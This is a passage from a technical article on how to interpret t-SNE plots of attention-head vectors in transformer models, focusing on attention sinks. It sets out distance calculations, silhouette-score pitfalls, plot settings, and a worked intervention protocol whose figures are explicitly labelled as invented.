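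Where the sink's value vector lies relative to the ordinary value vectors depends on how strongly the ordinary ones share a direction. If they pointed in all directions equally, their mean would be zero, and a near-zero sink value would lie near their centre. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the cosine between two ordinary values is typically about 0.1 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.4 in Gemma models, so the mean is some way from zero. The sink's value also tends to point slightly away from this mean. The table gives squared distances for ordinary values of length 1 and a sink value of length 0.05 to 0.30 whose cosine with the others is between −0.1 and −0.2.

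| Cosine between ordinary values | Between two ordinary values | From an ordinary value to the mean | From an ordinary value to the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Llama, Mistral) | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 0.4 (Gemma) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 to 1.2 |

In Llama and Mistral, an ordinary token's value vector would be clearly closer to the sink's than to that of a typical other ordinary token, even though the sink's isn't at the mean. The sink could therefore disrupt a plot much as a central point does. In Gemma, the sink's value vector is only slightly closer, if at all. Tokens with a close match elsewhere in the data, such as the same word in a similar sentence, would avoid this problem in any model because the match would be closer than the sink.

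Pooling could make the disruption worse. Suppose 200 identical sink values are the nearest neighbours of some token. t-SNE can't narrow that token's neighbourhood to 30 effective neighbours, because all 200 remain equally near. It ends up putting almost all the token's similarity on the sink copies and hardly any on tokens of the same kind. If this happened to many tokens, their groups could disappear from the plot.

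All of this is an inference from measured lengths and angles, and none of these papers tested it on a t-SNE plot of value vectors. It also assumes that the ordinary value vectors are roughly equally far apart, which may not be true in a real model.

### Patterns that deserve a closer look

Plots of this kind have still led to discoveries. In one head of a vision transformer, Yeh and colleagues saw that the query and key of each image patch formed a tight pair, well separated from the others. The attention weights confirmed that each patch attended only to itself, and the head's learned query and key matrices had a correlation of 0.94. In BERT, some heads in layer 3 produced spirals. Colouring the points by position suggested that each token attended to the next one, and the attention weights confirmed this too. One of the experts nevertheless asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?"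 In both cases, the evidence that the pattern was real came from the weights.

A plot of a sink head's vectors is most useful for showing that vectors from different inputs are nearly the same, provided that the inputs don't share a start marker. Suppose we give Qwen3-4B, which has no such marker, many texts that begin with different words. If the first tokens' keys formed one island while the keys of the same words later in the text did not, that would be good evidence that the first position gives different words nearly the same key. Stretching the axes can change the island's size, but not whether the keys are identical.

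A plot can also suggest which tokens to examine. In Llama-2-7B, only some full stops develop massive activations. A plot of that model's keys from before the rotation might place a few full stops beside the start marker and the rest among the ordinary words. The full stops beside the marker would be the obvious candidates for additional sinks, and their attention weights would show whether they are sinks.

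## How can a conclusion drawn from such a plot be tested?

Anyone who can run the model can compute a head's scores, weights and outputs directly, and so can replace most conclusions drawn from a t-SNE plot with measurements. The plot is then needed only to help choose what to measure.

### "The sink key is closer to the queries"

Sun and colleagues interpret their plot of a sink head this way, and say that the closeness creates large logit gaps. The gaps are easy to check. For a sink token $s$ and a query $i$, one number compares the sink's score with all the others together:

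$$G_i = s_{is} - \ln\sum_{j \le i,\; j \ne s} e^{s_{ij}}, \qquad \alpha_{is} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-G_i}}$$

At $G_i = 0$ the sink gets half of the weight, and at $G_i = 3$ it gets 95%. Subtracting the average of the other scores instead can be misleading. Suppose the sink scores 5, one other token scores 6 and eight tokens score 0. The sink's score is 4.3 above the average of the others, but the sink gets only 27% of the weight, and $G_i$ is −1.0.

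One could test the claim by plotting histograms of $G_i$ over all the queries in many texts, one for the sink head and one for an ordinary head. In a strong sink head, nearly all of the histogram lies above 0. If a head uses the sink for only some queries, its histogram may have two peaks, which an average would hide.

Large gaps still don't prove that the direction of the key causes them. Proving that requires an intervention on the key. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* removed the text sink's key direction from the keys of visual sinks in four vision-language models. This reduced the visual sinks' share of the attention within the image to zero, while removing a random direction left it unchanged. In one of the models, Pixtral, all the image keys are offset along the text sink's direction, so a key with no component in that direction would still stand out. The intervention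 on Pixtral therefore had to set the visual sinks' component to the median of the image keys instead of zero.

### "The values form separate groups"

The silhouette score, computed on the original vectors rather than the plotted points, can test whether groups that look separate in the plot really are. The groups should be defined by something other than the plot, such as token type or position, because otherwise the score is biased toward whatever clusters t-SNE happened to draw. Value vectors should be multiplied by the output matrix before scoring, so that the result doesn't depend on the head's arbitrary axes.

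Copies of the start marker can inflate the score. For example, a sample might contain 1,000 identical start-marker values and 1,000 ordinary values. At distances typical of Llama, two ordinary values are about 1.34 apart, and an ordinary value is about 1.05 from the start-marker value. Each copy scores 1, because its distance to the other copies is zero. Each ordinary value scores $(1.05-1.34)/1.34 = -0.22$, because it is closer to the start-marker value than to its own group. The average is 0.39, which looks like moderate separation even though the ordinary values don't form a compact group.

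Reporting the score for each group separately shows the problem. Deleting the duplicates doesn't solve it, because a group left with one member scores 0 under the usual convention, which Bergam and colleagues follow. For a start marker, reporting the two distances is simpler.

### "This token matters"

Multiplying the sink's value vector by a factor $\lambda$, with the attention weights held fixed, changes the head output by exactly

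$$\Delta o_i = -(1-\lambda)\,\alpha_{is}\, v_s$$

so the size of the change is known before anyone runs the experiment. What the experiment adds is the effect on the model's predictions. It needs a control that changes the output by the same amount in a random direction, because any change of that size might do some harm.

The study of visual sinks measured how the sinks affect both the attention output and the model's predictions. In the four full-attention models with these sinks, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Moving the sinks' keys to the median in every affected layer changed accuracy by at most three percentage points.

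Accuracy alone is too coarse a measure. The same edit lowered the accuracy of both InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-4-12B by three points, but it changed Gemma's predictions far more, as the larger values of its sinks would suggest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited predictions for the first answer token, which is 0 if nothing changes, was 0.001 in InternVL and 0.531 in Gemma. For a language model, the change in loss on ordinary text is similarly more sensitive than a benchmark score.

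The edit can also harm a model with only weak visual sinks, such as Qwen3-VL-2B, whose accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. Applying the edit only to the upper three quarters of the layers restored its accuracy, so the loss came from changing keys in the early layers.

### Settings for a more trustworthy plot

Most advice on t-SNE settings comes from biology. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends starting from the first two principal components instead of random positions. It also recommends combining the usual perplexity of 30 with a second one equal to 1% of the number of points, and setting the learning rate (the step size of the optimization) to a twelfth of the number of points if that exceeds 200, the usual value.

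One way to test a plot is to score it on three measures: the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that the plot preserves, the share of neighbouring groups that stay neighbours, and the rank correlation between distances in the data and on the plot. On 15,500 artificial points in fifteen groups, the default t-SNE did better than PCA on the first measure and much worse on the other two.

| | Neighbours kept | Neighbouring groups kept | Distance correlation |
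|---|---|---|---|
| Default t-SNE | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| PCA | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

PCA initialization improved both large-scale measures without worsening the first measure. Reporting all three with any plot of queries and keys would let readers see whether distances between groups mean anything.

PCA initialization also makes the plot reproducible, but a reproducible plot can still be wrong, and a single fixed start doesn't show how much the layout depends on the starting positions. Several plots from random starts are therefore worth making as well. If two groups are neighbours in one plot and far apart in the next, the plotted distance between them is not evidence of how similar they are.

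Sinks are a difficult case for these settings. Kobak and Berens warn that a rare, isolated group can end up in the middle of the plot, because a large perplexity attracts its points to unrelated groups. Ten thousand keys from texts of 1,000 tokens include only ten first tokens. Each has only nine others like it, so at a perplexity of 30 about twenty of its neighbours must be ordinary tokens. The sample should therefore contain more sink tokens than the largest perplexity used. But a large set of near-identical sink vectors can distort the rest of the plot, so the plot should also be made without the sinks to check whether the other groups change.

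A PCA plot beside the t-SNE plot helps to check conclusions about outliers and central points, especially if its axes are labelled with the share of variance they explain. Colouring the points by vector length shows information that t-SNE discards. Yeh and colleagues used this colouring to notice the unequal lengths of GPT-2's queries and keys.

The area of each dot can show the average attention weight that the token receives. The length of the token's key vector is not a reliable substitute for this weight. In the study of visual sinks, a short key was a good sign of a sink in some models, but in the worst case it separated sinks from other image tokens no better than chance.

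### What varying the perplexity can establish

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) includes one of the more thorough perplexity checks in work on language models. The researchers tested code models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, which are now outdated. They plotted the vectors of tokens from 100 Python programs after each layer, not queries, keys or values. For every layer of every model, they varied the perplexity from 5 to 50 and ran t-SNE until it converged. Higher values made the clusters tighter but left the overall arrangement similar. They concluded that perplexity didn't affect their finding that tokens cluster by type and not by their grammatical relations in the program.

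This is good evidence that the clusters by type aren't an artefact of one perplexity. It doesn't show how strong they are, because the impostor datasets of Bergam and colleagues produce the same plots as the originals at every perplexity. It is also weak evidence about relations between clusters. Anand and colleagues point out that the clusters for `def`, parentheses and colons aren't close together, although these tokens belong together in a function definition. Such distances can depend on the random start, and the paper doesn't report trying different starts.

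Their test in the original space gave a different picture. DirectProbe, a method that needs no trained classifier, groups labelled vectors into regions and then checks whether new examples fall into the right ones. Anand and colleagues gave it pairs of tokens, each consisting of a Python keyword and a name, and asked whether the two belonged to the same construct. With vectors from the last layer of GraphCodeBERT, it recognized 86% of the pairs that did and 75% of those that didn't, where guessing would give 50%. The vectors therefore contain a good deal of information about this relation, even though related tokens don't lie close together on the plot. (The models did worse when the task was to predict how far apart two tokens are in the syntax tree.)

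### Change the axes and plot again

Attention allows a check that blood cells don't. Yeh and colleagues shifted and rescaled queries and keys, which leaves the attention weights intact, to make their plots easier to interpret. The same freedom can serve to try to break a pattern, because a pattern that depends on the choice of axes can't explain what the head does:

1. Apply a moderate change. For example, double the queries and halve the keys, or shift all the keys by a vector as long as a typical key (after the rotation, in models with rotary encoding). For values, stretch some directions by up to 2, shrink others by as much, and undo this in the output matrix.
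2. Recompute the attention weights and the head's contribution to the residual stream. They must agree with the originals apart from rounding.
3. Plot again with the same settings, and compare the difference with the differences between random starts.
4. Distrust whatever moved by more than that. If the sink keys were next to the queries and are now far away, their closeness was a result of the axes.

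In the third step, counting how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours are still the same is more precise than using the plot. Passing the check doesn't confirm a conclusion, because a pattern can survive these changes and still be very weak.

### Axes with a stated meaning

Another solution is to avoid unlabelled axes. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tool for studying attention heads, which opens with a scatter plot in which every dot is a head. The user chooses what each axis and the colour stand for, such as the layer or the "induction score", a head's average attention to the token it would need to continue a repeated sequence. A dot's position is then a measurement that doesn't depend on a random start or on which other heads are in the plot. To look for sinks, one could plot each head's average attention weight on the first token against the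 length of its output vector. Heads with a strong sink and little output would then be in one corner.

Such a plot is limited by its measures. The induction score counts only exact repetitions, so it misses a head that attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after the rhyming word "dream".

The same idea works for tokens. The study of visual sinks plots each image token by angle and distance from the centre. The angle shows how similar the token's key is to the text sink's key, and the distance shows how much attention the token receives. Only the sinks are both far from the centre and in the text sink's direction.

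HeadVis also includes PCA plots of a head's queries, keys and outputs, which Luger and colleagues use to form hypotheses, not to test them. In one head of Claude Haiku 3.5, the plots separated three behaviours, one of which links the two tokens of a year such as 1776. The plots didn't show that the head does this strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. The researchers found this by varying the year in a fixed prompt. The plots include only the pairs of tokens with the largest attention outputs, so a sink with a short value vector could be missing from them.

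Another case from Luger and colleagues shows why an intervention needs a comparison. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head gave 87% of the attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". They suspected that the head avoids linking places that belong together, and that an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the "a". When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention to "a" fell to 8%. But the median for the other 51 African countries was 27%, so much of the drop came from removing Ivory Coast, and only the difference between 27% and 8% supports the hypothesis.

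### A protocol for one suspected sink head

Suppose a t-SNE plot shows the keys of first tokens in a separate cluster near the queries. The model has no start marker, and the sample consists of 400 texts that begin with different words, each 256 tokens long. All figures in this example are invented.

1. **Split the texts.** Use 200 texts to choose the head and the token, and the other 200 for everything that follows. Someone who picks the most striking of a thousand heads will otherwise overestimate the effect.
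2. **Measure the weights.** The first token gets 85% of the weight on average, compared with 2.4% under even attention.
3. **Compute the gaps.** The median of $G_i$ is 2.0, which corresponds to a weight of 88%, and 95% of queries are above 0.4. In an ordinary head of the same layer, the median is −4.0, or about 2%.
4. **Compare the keys.** After subtracting the mean key, the first tokens' keys have an average cosine similarity of 0.97. The keys of the same words later in the texts, taken before the rotation, have a similarity of only 0.10, so the position matters and not the word.
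5. **Measure the contribution.** For a typical query, the sink's part of the head output has length 0.088, and the other tokens' part has length 0.030. The whole attention block adds a vector of length 1.5, so the sink dominates this head but makes up only about 6% of the block's output.
6. **Intervene.** Change one thing at a time in this head and measure the loss on the same texts.

| Change | Loss |
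|---|---|
| None | 2.500 |
| Set the first token's cached value to zero | 2.501 |
| Change the output by the same amount in a random direction | 2.501 |
| Remove the head | 2.503 |
| Block later tokens' attention to the first token | 2.530 |
| Block their attention to one random ordinary token | 2.500 |

These differences are small enough that their uncertainty should be estimated by computing the difference for each text separately. If they are confirmed, the sink's value helps the predictions no more than a random vector of the same length. Blocking the sink does more harm because it makes the other tokens' weights about eight times as large, which increases their part of the output from 0.030 to about 0.25. The head therefore needs the first token as a place to put its weight, although the model predicts these texts almost as well without the head.

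The model may need the head on other kinds of text. The Llama head that was dormant on Wikipedia and active on code would also have looked dispensable in a test on Wikipedia alone, so researchers should repeat the interventions on code, mathematics and dialogue before removing the head.
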